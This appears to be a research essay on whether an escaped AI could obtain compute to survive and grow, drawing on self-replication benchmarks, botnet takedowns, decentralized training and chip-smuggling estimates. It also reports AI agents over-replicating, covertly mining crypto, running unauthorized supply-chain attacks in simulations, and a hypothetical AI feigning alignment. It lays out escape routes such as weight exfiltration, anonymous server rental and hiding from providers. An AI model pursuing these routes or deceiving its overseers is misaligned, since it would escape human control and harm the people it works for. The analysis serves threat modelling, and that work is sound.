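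The results for Claude and GPT show even less about whether those models could escape. The results, including Opus 4.6's 81 percent, measure only how well a frontier model can install somebody else's 119 GB model. To escape, a frontier model would have to get its own weights out of its developer's systems, or recreate them, and then find the larger machines it probably needs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the component skills one at a time. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time across 11 replication tests. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent. The tests come from *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Black and colleagues with 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, copying them to new machines, and staying there. The tasks are simplified,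 and most use imitations of services such as cloud providers and payment processors. UK AISI points out that a model that fails them probably can't replicate on its own, but one that passes them all might still fail to put the steps together.

In those tests, models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto machines and remain there. UK AISI judged them unlikely to succeed under real conditions and found no model that tried to replicate without prompting. The Palisade results suggest that models have since become much better at copying themselves, at least onto undefended machines. They provide little evidence about how well the copies can remain there, because nobody was trying to remove them.

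*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models replicate too much when a task gives them a reason to make copies. It gave 21 models control of a cluster of machines and realistic jobs, such as keeping a busy service fast. More than half showed a marked tendency to make too many copies. In ten trials of the busy-service job, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct always created more copies than it needed, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did on the same job. These agents had permission to add copies on the cluster, so the result is more about wastefulness than escape, but it suggests that demand for computing power can grow without any plan to seize it.

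Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more cautious about the whole field in their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they considered point in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which excludes the later models that did best in Palisade's tests. They also point out that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. Nobody is going to release a self-copying AI onto the internet to see how far it gets, so some doubt about these experiments will remain however capable the models become.

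### Why the requirement keeps falling

The hardware needed for a given level of ability shrinks every year. Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. The amount of hardware per task has presumably fallen more slowly, because prices also reflect competition between sellers and cheaper chips. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold a year and computing capacity 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. That figure excludes further gains from smaller and better models.

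The best AI performance also reaches home computers within about a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. In a 2026 example from the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.6-27B had the same success rate as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released two months before the results came out. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen's weights take up 13.5 GB, so they fit in the 32 GB of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which draws less than 600 watts. Air and colleagues didn't test the model on such a card, but they note that it is well below the limit of 40 billion parameters that Epoch AI uses for this class of hardware.

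A result on one task is weak evidence, because small models often do better on tests than in long, varied work. For a gaming card to run a model as capable as K3 within a year, a model with 40 billion parameters would have to match one with 2.8 trillion, 70 times its size. A small model may match K3 on particular benchmarks well before it does so in general.

A related change is that an AI running on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed models. The four-month figure came from a general index of benchmarks, and the eight-month figure came from METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. A skill that exists only inside a few companies today is therefore likely to be available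 to anyone with a suitable server in about half a year, and later to people with much less computing power.

Falling costs weaken the first premise if a fixed level of ability is enough to do the harm. They matter less if the AI has to be stronger than the people and AI systems opposing it, since its opponents benefit too.

### Training a stronger successor

Computing power looks most like a real limit at the third level. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Suppose an escaped AI had the thousand B300 servers described above, all in one place with fast links between them, and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed, which is typical for large training runs. A run of that size would take about 13 months, compared with more than a thousand years on a single server.

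A successor to today's models would need more computation than Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A training run five times the size of Grok 4's would occupy the thousand servers for more than five years. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run to find out which changes to the model and its training are worth making.

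An escaped AI might try to make up for its lack of chips by being clever. Researchers have debated a similar question about AI companies, which is whether AI systems that took over the research could speed it up enormously without more hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out the main objection, which it credits to Epoch AI. The objection is that machine learning research relies on experiments, which need computing power, so past some point additional researchers would just be waiting for the same chips.

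Economists have a formula for this kind of situation. Let K be computing power, L the amount of research labor and Y the speed of progress in AI software. Then

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α sets the relative weight of the two inputs, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, each input limits how much the other can contribute. As L grows without bound, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K. Forethought sets α to one half, so with K fixed at 1 the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present speed.

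The result then depends on ρ. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a value of about −0.4. At that value, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. Estimates from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

Forethought argues that these estimates are too pessimistic for AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while the debate concerns changes of many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In addition, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A critic could reply that only experiments near the scale of the largest models are informative, and their number is fixed. Forethought answers that such experiments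 have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow down. It estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Even so, it gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could increase effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

Evidence from inside the companies doesn't settle the matter yet. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. A doubling is below the ceiling for nearly every value in dispute, and Anthropic was also adding chips at the time.

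The formula gives a much lower ceiling for an escaped AI, because the ceiling is proportional to K and an escaped AI's K is smaller. With 18,000 H100-equivalents, it would have about 1/94 of the 1.7 million that OpenAI could use at the end of 2025, so the last column below divides Forethought's ceilings by 94.

| ρ | Fastest progress with the developer's computing power | Fastest progress with 1/94 as much |
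|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times the developer's present speed | 0.02 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 0.06 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 0.3 times |
| −0.15 | 102 times | 1.1 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 11 times |

At Epoch AI's value of ρ, the escaped AI would do research at about 6 percent of its maker's speed, even with unlimited intelligence. At −0.2, the pessimistic end of Forethought's range, it would reach a third of its maker's speed. The AI could overtake a company that kept working as it does today only if ρ were very close to zero. The comparison favors OpenAI somewhat, since much of the company's computing power goes to serving customers. But it favors the AI more. The AI's researchers are agents that run on the same 8,000 chips as its experiments, so every chip used for thinking is unavailable for experiments, and the AI could never get near the speeds given here. The comparison also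 leaves out the AI researchers that OpenAI could use.

Forethought's counterarguments are also somewhat weaker at this scale. Its example of a near-frontier experiment uses 1 percent of a company's computing power, which for OpenAI is about as much as the entire thousand-server fleet has. However, all of these numbers come from applying the formula far beyond the range where anyone has tested it, so they only roughly indicate how large the handicap is.

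An escaped AI could improve with less computing power than it would need to train a successor from scratch. It could write better software around its existing model. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best such software raised average success on a set of coding tasks by almost 40 percent compared with a basic setup. The AI could also train its existing weights further on a narrow skill, or wait for a company to release a stronger open-weight model and download it. That model might not share its aims, so an AI that cared about those aims would face its own alignment problem. But as long as companies keep publishing models a few months behind the frontier, a lack of chips for training does not prevent an escaped AI from getting stronger models.

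### Harm that needs only one server

Some kinds of harm may not require growth. A cyberattack needs enough skill to find a weakness and enough computing power to exploit it once. At 64 agents per server, the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have fitted on 11 servers. Fraud needs even less computing power. One server could hold dozens of simultaneous conversations with victims, and would cover its cost if those conversations brought in $1,300 a day.

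Attacks on the software supply chain, which hide malicious code in programs that other people install, need especially little computing power from the attacker because the victims' own computers spread the code. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations, without authorization, more often than the company's earlier models. The simulations tested behavior rather than escape, but a shortage of chips would offer little protection against this kind of attack.

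The usual reply is that defenders have far more computing power. They could match a thousand servers with less than a thousandth of the world's AI chips, and they would have better models, including unreleased ones. They can search their own software for weaknesses before an attacker does, and screen messages and payments for fraud on a scale that no small group of agents could equal. This advantage should matter in a long contest. An AI that tried to keep control of systems on the internet, or to compete with AI companies in research, would be at a severe disadvantage.

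Defenders' advantage in computing power counts for less when the attack is over quickly, or when the victim is a hospital, a small software project or another organization without large data centers of its own. Defenders also have to notice that something is wrong. Air and colleagues compare their estimate of 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder, a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant. In July, OpenAI had an overwhelming advantage in computing power over its own agents, but the response still began 22 days after an alert that could have prompted it.

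The first premise is therefore false for some serious harms and plausible for the largest ones. The time available is d × log₂(N/S). If the AI starts with one server and an attack needs only one, N equals S and the time is zero. Acting at scale takes a thousand servers, or about ten doublings from one. Matching the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would take about 94,000 servers, or 16 to 17 doublings.

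## Using machines that are already running

An escaped AI could grow by adding machines that others have already bought and connected to the internet. It could rent servers from a cloud company, hijack other people's accounts and clusters, or hack large numbers of ordinary computers. Premise 2 is that it can't do this without someone noticing it or shutting it out. Criminals have used all three methods for years, which gives some evidence of how long each method works and what ends it.

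### Rented servers

Renting servers takes more money than skill. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips costs about $50 an hour, according to *Orion-100B*, a post by Macrocosmos, a company that trains models over the internet. Spheron's price for eight of the newer B300s was about the same. At that rate, a thousand servers cost around $1.3 million a day, or $39 million a month. Enough machines exist, though many will be in use by other customers.

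Models could already do much of the practical work of renting computers in 2025. In its RepliBench tests, UK AISI found that models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and paying in cryptocurrency. They also had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But they completely failed the test of getting through the identity checks that providers run on customers. UK AISI concluded that they would have trouble using ordinary banks and payment systems without human help. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the failure is weak evidence about what a current model could do.

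Dishonest renters often lose access to machines because they don't pay the bill. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Nebraska man who had opened cloud accounts under false identities and used them to mine cryptocurrency. In about eight months of 2021, he ran up more than $3.5 million in unpaid charges and mined coins worth nearly $1 million. At today's prices, $3.5 million would rent about a dozen eight-chip servers for the same eight months. One person therefore obtained well over the computing power an AI needs to survive, but far less than a thousand servers would provide.

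An AI that paid its bills would give the provider much less reason to investigate. The provider can see the account, the payments and how hard the chips are working, but a server running AI agents looks much the same whether or not a person controls them. Something else would have to go wrong before the provider noticed, such as a bank blocking a payment or a victim tracing an attack back to the server. For rented machines, premise 2 therefore depends mostly on where the AI gets its money and what it does with the computing power.

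### Hijacked accounts and clusters

An AI that hijacks machines shifts the cost of running them to their owners. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) suggests that a significant fraction of the world's AI chips could be idle for long periods, so the potential supply is large. But most of these chips are in data centers with professional security staff, and the AI would have to gain access and keep it.

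Thieves already steal access to AI services. In May 2024, the security firm Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the account holders' expense. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, enough to rent about 35 eight-chip servers. Charges that large are hard to overlook, so this kind of theft tends to end when the account holder or the cloud company notices them.

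Stolen access of this kind would also be of limited use to an escaped AI. It would let the AI query a different model that the service already runs, but to run more copies of itself, the AI would need control of servers where it could load its own weights. The other model's developer can also read the requests and close the account.

Covert cryptocurrency miners look for servers they can control. The closest case to an AI doing this is ROME, the agent that mined on Alibaba Cloud's training servers until a firewall flagged its traffic. Police have found some illegal mines through their electricity use, but slow jobs or a security alert are more likely to expose a miner on a hijacked server. By Mandiant's count, which excludes intruders nobody ever found, half of intruders last longer than ten days before the victim detects them.

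If each hijacked server leads to more than one other being hijacked in those ten days, before its owner removes the AI, the number of hijacked servers grows even though every intrusion eventually fails. Epidemiologists reason the same way about an infection from which every patient recovers.

### Botnets

A botnet is a large group of hacked devices that take orders from one operator. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities took down four botnets, named Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the four botnets had together compromised more than three million devices, mostly hardware such as home routers and web cameras. Their operators used them to flood websites with traffic, often demanding payment to stop.

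Kimwolf shows how fast such a network can spread. It branched off from Aisuru in October 2025 and had taken over more than two million Android TV boxes by mid-January, according to ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026). If it had started from one device, it would have had to double 21 times, or about every five days, to reach two million. Its real pace was slower because Aisuru gave it a head start. Kimwolf's growth slowed after the security firm Synthient published the weakness it was exploiting.

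Sality lasted far longer, from 2003, when it began as a virus that infected program files, until 31 August 2026. At its peak it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Sality had no central server for the police to seize, since the infected computers passed instructions to one another. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, explains that each infected machine kept a list of well-connected peers, and that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike filled those lists with false entries until the machines could no longer reach each other or the operator.

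| Botnet | Size | Active | What disrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | Up to 1 million at its peak; about 15,000 at the end | 2003 to August 2026 | Researchers corrupted its lists of peers, and police seized its web domains |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | More than 3 million together | Aisuru from late 2024; all four until March 2026 | Police seized domains and servers |
| Android TV box network | More than 1.3 million in over 200 countries | Until about November 2026 | Security firms worked with Japan's National Police Agency |

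The last row comes from Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026). Police and security firms dealt with all of these networks in a single year, which shows that defenders can break up very large ones but that new ones keep appearing.

Aisuru and its related botnets had much shorter lives than Sality, which drew less attention. They launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some of them on US Defense Department addresses, which gave investigators a strong reason to pursue them. For its last eight years or so, Sality mainly stole cryptocurrency by changing the payment addresses that people copied and pasted. CrowdStrike estimates that its operator took at least $150,000 this way, enough to rent one eight-chip B200 server for about four months. The operator may have had other income, but an AI could not have bought a lot of computing power with Sality's earnings.

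### Why a million hacked devices are not a data center

The devices in these botnets can send traffic well but are poorly suited to running large models. A TV box typically has between 1 and 4 GB of memory. If each one could spare 1 GB, a single copy of Kimi K3, with its 1,561 GB of weights, would need about 1,600 of them. Two million boxes would have room for about 1,250 copies, but that number overstates their usefulness because the boxes holding each copy would have to work together.

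A language model computes each token by passing numbers through its layers in order. If 1,600 boxes each hold a slice of the model, the data for every token has to pass through all of them in turn. A message between two homes on the internet might take 20 milliseconds, so one token would take 32 seconds, even if the boxes did their own arithmetic instantly. A 500-token answer would take almost four and a half hours, whereas vLLM's 16-chip machine could produce it in under two seconds. The boxes could process many conversations at once, which would raise total output, but each agent would still work slowly.

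The chain would also keep breaking. If each box is switched on and reachable 99 percent of the time, the chance that all 1,600 are available at once is 0.99^1600, or about one in ten million. The operator would need several spares for each slice of the model, and would have to replace boxes constantly as their owners unplugged them.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, is a smaller problem for inference. For each token, one machine sends the next only the model's intermediate results, perhaps 32 kilobytes. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI, and could carry about 230 tokens a second. Splitting a model across several data center servers is quite practical because each server holds a large part of the model and the data passes through only a few machines.

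Gaming computers are a more plausible target than TV boxes. A model like Qwen3.6-27B fits on one high-end gaming card, so a copy would not depend on any other machine. But the AI would have to be small or hand its work to a small model, and the owner might notice a card drawing several hundred watts all night. High-end gaming cards are also much scarcer than the cheap, badly protected devices that nobody looks at, which made up the networks that reached millions of devices.

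### Training over the internet

Training puts far more strain on the connections. When many machines train one model in the usual way, they must exchange their corrections to the weights after every step. Epoch AI uses the example of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model from late 2024 with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one full set of corrections over a 60-megabit connection takes about eight days. The training had about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take roughly 5,000 years.

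Researchers have found ways to avoid most of this delay. With a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging corrections, which would cut the 5,000 years to ten. Rounding the corrections from 32 bits to 4 makes them eight times smaller, which would bring the total to a little over a year. Participants can also send only the largest corrections, or send one part of the model while still training another.

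These shortcuts make training less effective, and the penalty grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result. It still concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent training at frontier scale, and that assembling enough chips is the harder problem.

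*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave as they liked. According to the newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*), there were about 20 participants, each with eight B200 GPUs rather than a home computer, and the result is comparable to a good model from 2023 or 2024. Every participant had to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos objects that this limits the model to what fits in the smallest participant's memory, and that almost nobody can take part at $50 an hour. Macrocosmos has since reported a run at the scale of a hundred billion parameters.

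A single modest cluster can do more. In August 2026, the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters. The plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems. Each system is a cabinet with 72 chips, so the run uses 792 chips.

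| Training run | Calculations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, over the internet | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Largest internet runs by the end of 2025 | up to 6 × 10^23 | 1/800 |
| Marin, 11 cabinets for three months | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1/185 |
| A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 | 1/25 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| A network with as much money in it as Bitcoin | 3 × 10^27 | 6 times |

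In the Folding@home and Bitcoin rows, Epoch AI guesses how large an internet training network could become. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, was once faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Bitcoin's miners have invested about $30 billion in equipment. Internet training has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 and frontier training about fivefold, so Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts the trends will hold and does not expect internet training to catch up this decade.

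An escaped AI would have a harder time than either of those projects, since it would have to recruit participants without telling them what they were joining, or hack computers and replace the ones it lost. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil calls frontier training across ordinary computers almost impossible, but thinks it might be possible across several small data centers. This seems right, because small data centers can hold whole models and have much better connections than homes, and an AI would need only a few owners to cooperate or fail to notice.

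AI companies' big training runs are also becoming less dependent on a single big site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that by November 2026 clusters of more than 100,000 chips were outgrowing single data centers for lack of power and cooling.

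These companies connect their sites with dedicated fiber rather than the public internet. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement for one such system, gives a capacity of 136 terabits a second between two data centers 83 kilometers apart, more than two million times the speed of a home upload. A signal makes the round trip in 0.9 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light in glass. Dedicated fiber has owners and contracts, so a company that splits its training between sites is about as visible as one that trains at a single site. Smaller runs are harder to see. Epoch AI points out that, because models can be trained over the internet, governments can regulate only those above a certain size by watching large data centers.

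### How large a rogue population could become

Ånestrand (2025) gives a detailed guess at the numbers in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on other writers' AI 2027 scenario. In Ånestrand's version, the first wave begins in mid-2026, after a company releases the weights of a model that can maintain itself in the cloud. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. Seventy percent of the first 100,000 do nothing but earn money, mostly to rent more computing power. States launched another 20 percent for cyberwarfare, and only 3 percent have destructive goals.

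The first date has passed, and Sourbut still listed full escape as hypothetical in October 2026. Many of the copies in the scenario would not be rogue in METR's sense, because people launched them on purpose and some still send those people their earnings. Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control them anymore.

The scenario also gives a reason to doubt the weak version of premise 2, in which somebody notices. A cloud provider becomes suspicious of several large accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run very demanding jobs, and works out that its customer may be a highly capable AI. If it told the authorities, they would probably confiscate the machines without compensation, so someone at the company copies the AI's weights and sells access to them instead. The scenario is fictional, but the incentive not to report is real, since a host that reports a paying customer loses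 the income.

In a comment on the scenario, Ånestrand expects the population to level off at no more than a few million because the models are so large. That fits the figures for K3 if 64 agents share a server and each server counts as 18 H100-equivalents.

| Agents | B300 servers | Share of the world's AI computing, March 2026 | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 0.14% | $2 million |
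| 1 million | 16,000 | 1.4% | $20 million |
| 3.6 million | 56,000 | 5% | $73 million |

The table gives only orders of magnitude. Its figures are based on constant rents, but renting 56,000 servers would change rents.

The 5 percent in the last row has come up in a dispute among AI safety researchers on an online forum. One side argued that rogue AIs of roughly human ability would be very hard to eliminate, even if the whole world tried, because a great many chips are untracked, a few countries with lax rules would be enough to supply the AIs, and small installations use too little power to stand out. They added that hacker groups and insurgencies have often survived determined efforts to destroy them. One participant said they had just rented three servers with eight H100s each without any identity check.

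The other side replied that the AIs would become easier to find as they multiplied. Preventing their crimes might be difficult, but stopping them from paying for computing power would be easier. They would also be competing with companies that have far more chips. The first side largely agreed with this last point. It did not claim that rogue AIs could hold 5 percent of the world's GPUs or compete with a well-funded company, and it expected their position to worsen as chipmakers handled new products more carefully. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether people could get rid of the AIs completely.

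The two sides also disagreed about what would happen if governments made AI companies slow down. Rogue AIs would not obey, so they might catch up. But a world that could agree on a slowdown could presumably also agree to cut off the rogue AIs' access to chips. The first side thought cutting off that access might be considerably harder than slowing down the companies.

Chip smuggling offers a rough check on the 5 percent figure. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 equals about 3 percent of the world's stock. Buyers can therefore get that many chips past a major government's controls, but it took a whole industry, several years, plenty of money, and customers who were not in hiding. An escaped AI would need a great many human helpers to match that, and it is much more plausible that one could survive on a few dozen servers.

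### A simple model of growth and removal

Suppose an escaped AI starts with one 10-kilowatt server and doubles its servers every month. After ten doublings it has 1,024 servers, which draw just over 10 MW. After seventeen it has about 131,000, which draw 1.3 GW, more than the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle site use. This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast, because nobody knows the doubling time.

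If defenders remove a fraction f of the servers at the end of each month, the number of servers is multiplied by 2 × (1 − f) every month, and the population shrinks if f is more than one half. Even when f is less than one half, a population that starts with one server may die out by chance while it is still small. If removals are independent, the probability of this is (f / (1 − f))².

| Share removed each month | Monthly change | Passes 10 MW after | Passes 1 GW after | Chance of dying out |
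|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2 | 10 months | 17 months | 0% |
| 25% | × 1.5 | 18 months | 29 months | 11% |
| 40% | × 1.2 | 38 months | 64 months | 44% |
| 50% | × 1 | Stays level on average | Stays level on average | Certain in the end |
| 60% | × 0.8 | Shrinks | Shrinks | Certain |

If people remove 40 percent of the AI's servers each month, it keeps growing but takes more than three years to reach 10 MW. Acting early is also much more effective than acting late. At that removal rate, a population with one server has a 44 percent chance of dying out, compared with 0.03 percent for a population with ten.

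Whatever the doubling time, defenders have to remove half of the servers within it to keep the population level. A population that doubled every week would grow sixteenfold in four weeks, so they would have to remove about 94 percent in that time. Copying takes an hour or less on a prepared target, so the doubling time depends mainly on how quickly the AI can find machines or money.

Money seriously limits how fast an AI can grow on rented servers. To double its servers in a month, it must earn twice the rent on each one, which at Spheron's price is about $2,600 a day, or $40 for each of the server's 64 agents. Although that seems low for skilled work, competition should push the price of honest work down toward the cost of running the model, because anyone can rent the same server, download the same kind of model and offer the same service. Crime may pay better, but it creates victims who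 complain.

The least realistic part of the model is that it removes servers one at a time. Defenders usually look for something that all of an intruder's machines have in common, and CrowdStrike cut off Sality's remaining 15,000 computers in one operation. A rogue population with a shared weakness could be lost in a day after growing for a year. A capable AI might try to avoid this by making its groups of servers different from each other, but that would take more work and make them harder to coordinate.

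### Hiding, improving and growing

In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Alexey Turchin argues that an escaped AI has three conflicting tasks. It has to hide from people and other AIs, improve itself so that it doesn't fall behind them, and gather money, allies and computing power. Gathering resources takes time away from improvement. Large training runs and gathering resources both make the AI easier to find, but it never gains an advantage if it only hides.

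The AI could hide for a while and then grow. Turchin accepts this but says that it would take longer than improving with unlimited computing power, and that other AI projects would keep advancing in the meantime. He compares a rogue AI to an AI startup that must also conceal its owner and goals.

A commenter objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, because outsiders know nothing about the runs of startups such as SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin conceded the point but replied that the startups' data center providers presumably know who the customer is. A provider that knows its customer can contact it if something looks wrong. An escaped AI would therefore also have to deceive its provider, or find one that doesn't care who its customers are.

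Spreading the work over many small sites would lessen the conflict without removing it. Each site would attract less attention, but training would need more computation for the same result, and the AI would have more hosts to deceive and more bills to pay.

Turchin therefore expects a rogue AI's main competitor to be an AI that never escapes. It would pretend to be aligned and form a pact with the owner of a large AI company, who wants power as much as it does. It could train openly on the company's chips.

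## Building new capacity: chips, grid connections and sites

A rogue AI with a pact like that would use existing data centers. An AI without such a partner, and without enough rented or hijacked machines, would need new data centers. Premise 3 is that an escaped AI cannot build new capacity fast or quietly. To test this, suppose an ordinary-looking company builds a data center with 100 MW of IT power whose real user is an escaped AI.

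### What 100 MW would buy

Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts chip power to IT power by multiplying by 1.74, a factor based on one of Nvidia's current systems. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore uses 1,740 watts of IT power, so 100 MW runs about 57,000 such chips. At the efficiency of the newer large sites, 100 MW runs around 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6 percent of the world's stock in March 2026.

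The chips would fill about 7,000 eight-chip servers, which could run about 450,000 agents at 64 per server. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about two months, compared with 13 months on the thousand servers in the earlier example. Such a site would be useful to an AI that aimed to do research and train a successor, but not to one that aimed only to survive.

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and network equipment and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. The example site would cost $3.8 billion. At Spheron's price, renting 7,000 servers costs about $9 million a day, so the same money would rent them for almost 14 months, including electricity. Renting also provides the machines immediately, if a cloud company has that many free. Building makes sense mainly for an AI that cloud companies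 turn away, or one that expects to run for years.

Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch AI describes a Google building in Nebraska where seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, can together remove about 210 MW of heat. The example site would need about four such towers. Including cooling and other losses, the site would draw up to 140 MW, nearly three times as much as a small city such as Albany.

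### Chips and memory in a sold-out market

Companies throughout the chip supply chain have little spare capacity. Heim told Scientific American that TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, cannot afford to build factories that might stand partly empty. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were asking for more. Memory makers also want to expand, but Heim says only a few companies can build the special factories they need, and those companies are fully booked.

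Memory is the tightest of these limits. Prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. The International Energy Agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Analysts think current production is enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year.

The example site would need 0.4 percent of that, so a small buyer's difficulty is its place in line rather than the total supply. The biggest companies order years ahead and are worth more to a supplier than an unknown newcomer. The newcomer probably has to buy what is left, late and at a markup, from a server maker or a reseller. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices on China's gray market, where buyers cannot order openly, at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, the servers for the example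 site would cost $3.9 billion to $5.2 billion instead of $2.6 billion.

Large orders also attract inspections. Epoch AI mentions a $120 million order, for about 2,400 chips, that was big enough for Nvidia to send staff to inspect the site. The example order is more than 20 times as large. An AI would need people to meet the inspectors, but it might have nothing to hide, because the chips would be where the company had said.

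### How many chips go missing

The best evidence on how many AI chips can disappear comes from smuggling into China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. As part of that work, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under US export controls. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS regards these marketplace data as patchy and probably unreliable.

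Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figures to 2025. Epoch AI made the estimate mentioned earlier in April 2026. All these estimates are very uncertain, as their 90 percent ranges show.

| Smuggled chips, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total for both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
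| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, and increased it for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells, which gave 700,000. The published total is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

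The biggest unknown is how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10 and 80 percent of it, with a median of 25 percent. That detection rate is higher than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals, although the chips from those deals are already gone by then.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved enough chips in 2025 to fill four sites like the one in the example. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British security think tank BISI, reports that US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so this scheme alone may have moved more than the example site needs. Another case in March 2026 involved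 750 servers worth about $170 million. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company in the autumn over the alleged smuggling of more than $300 million worth of servers.

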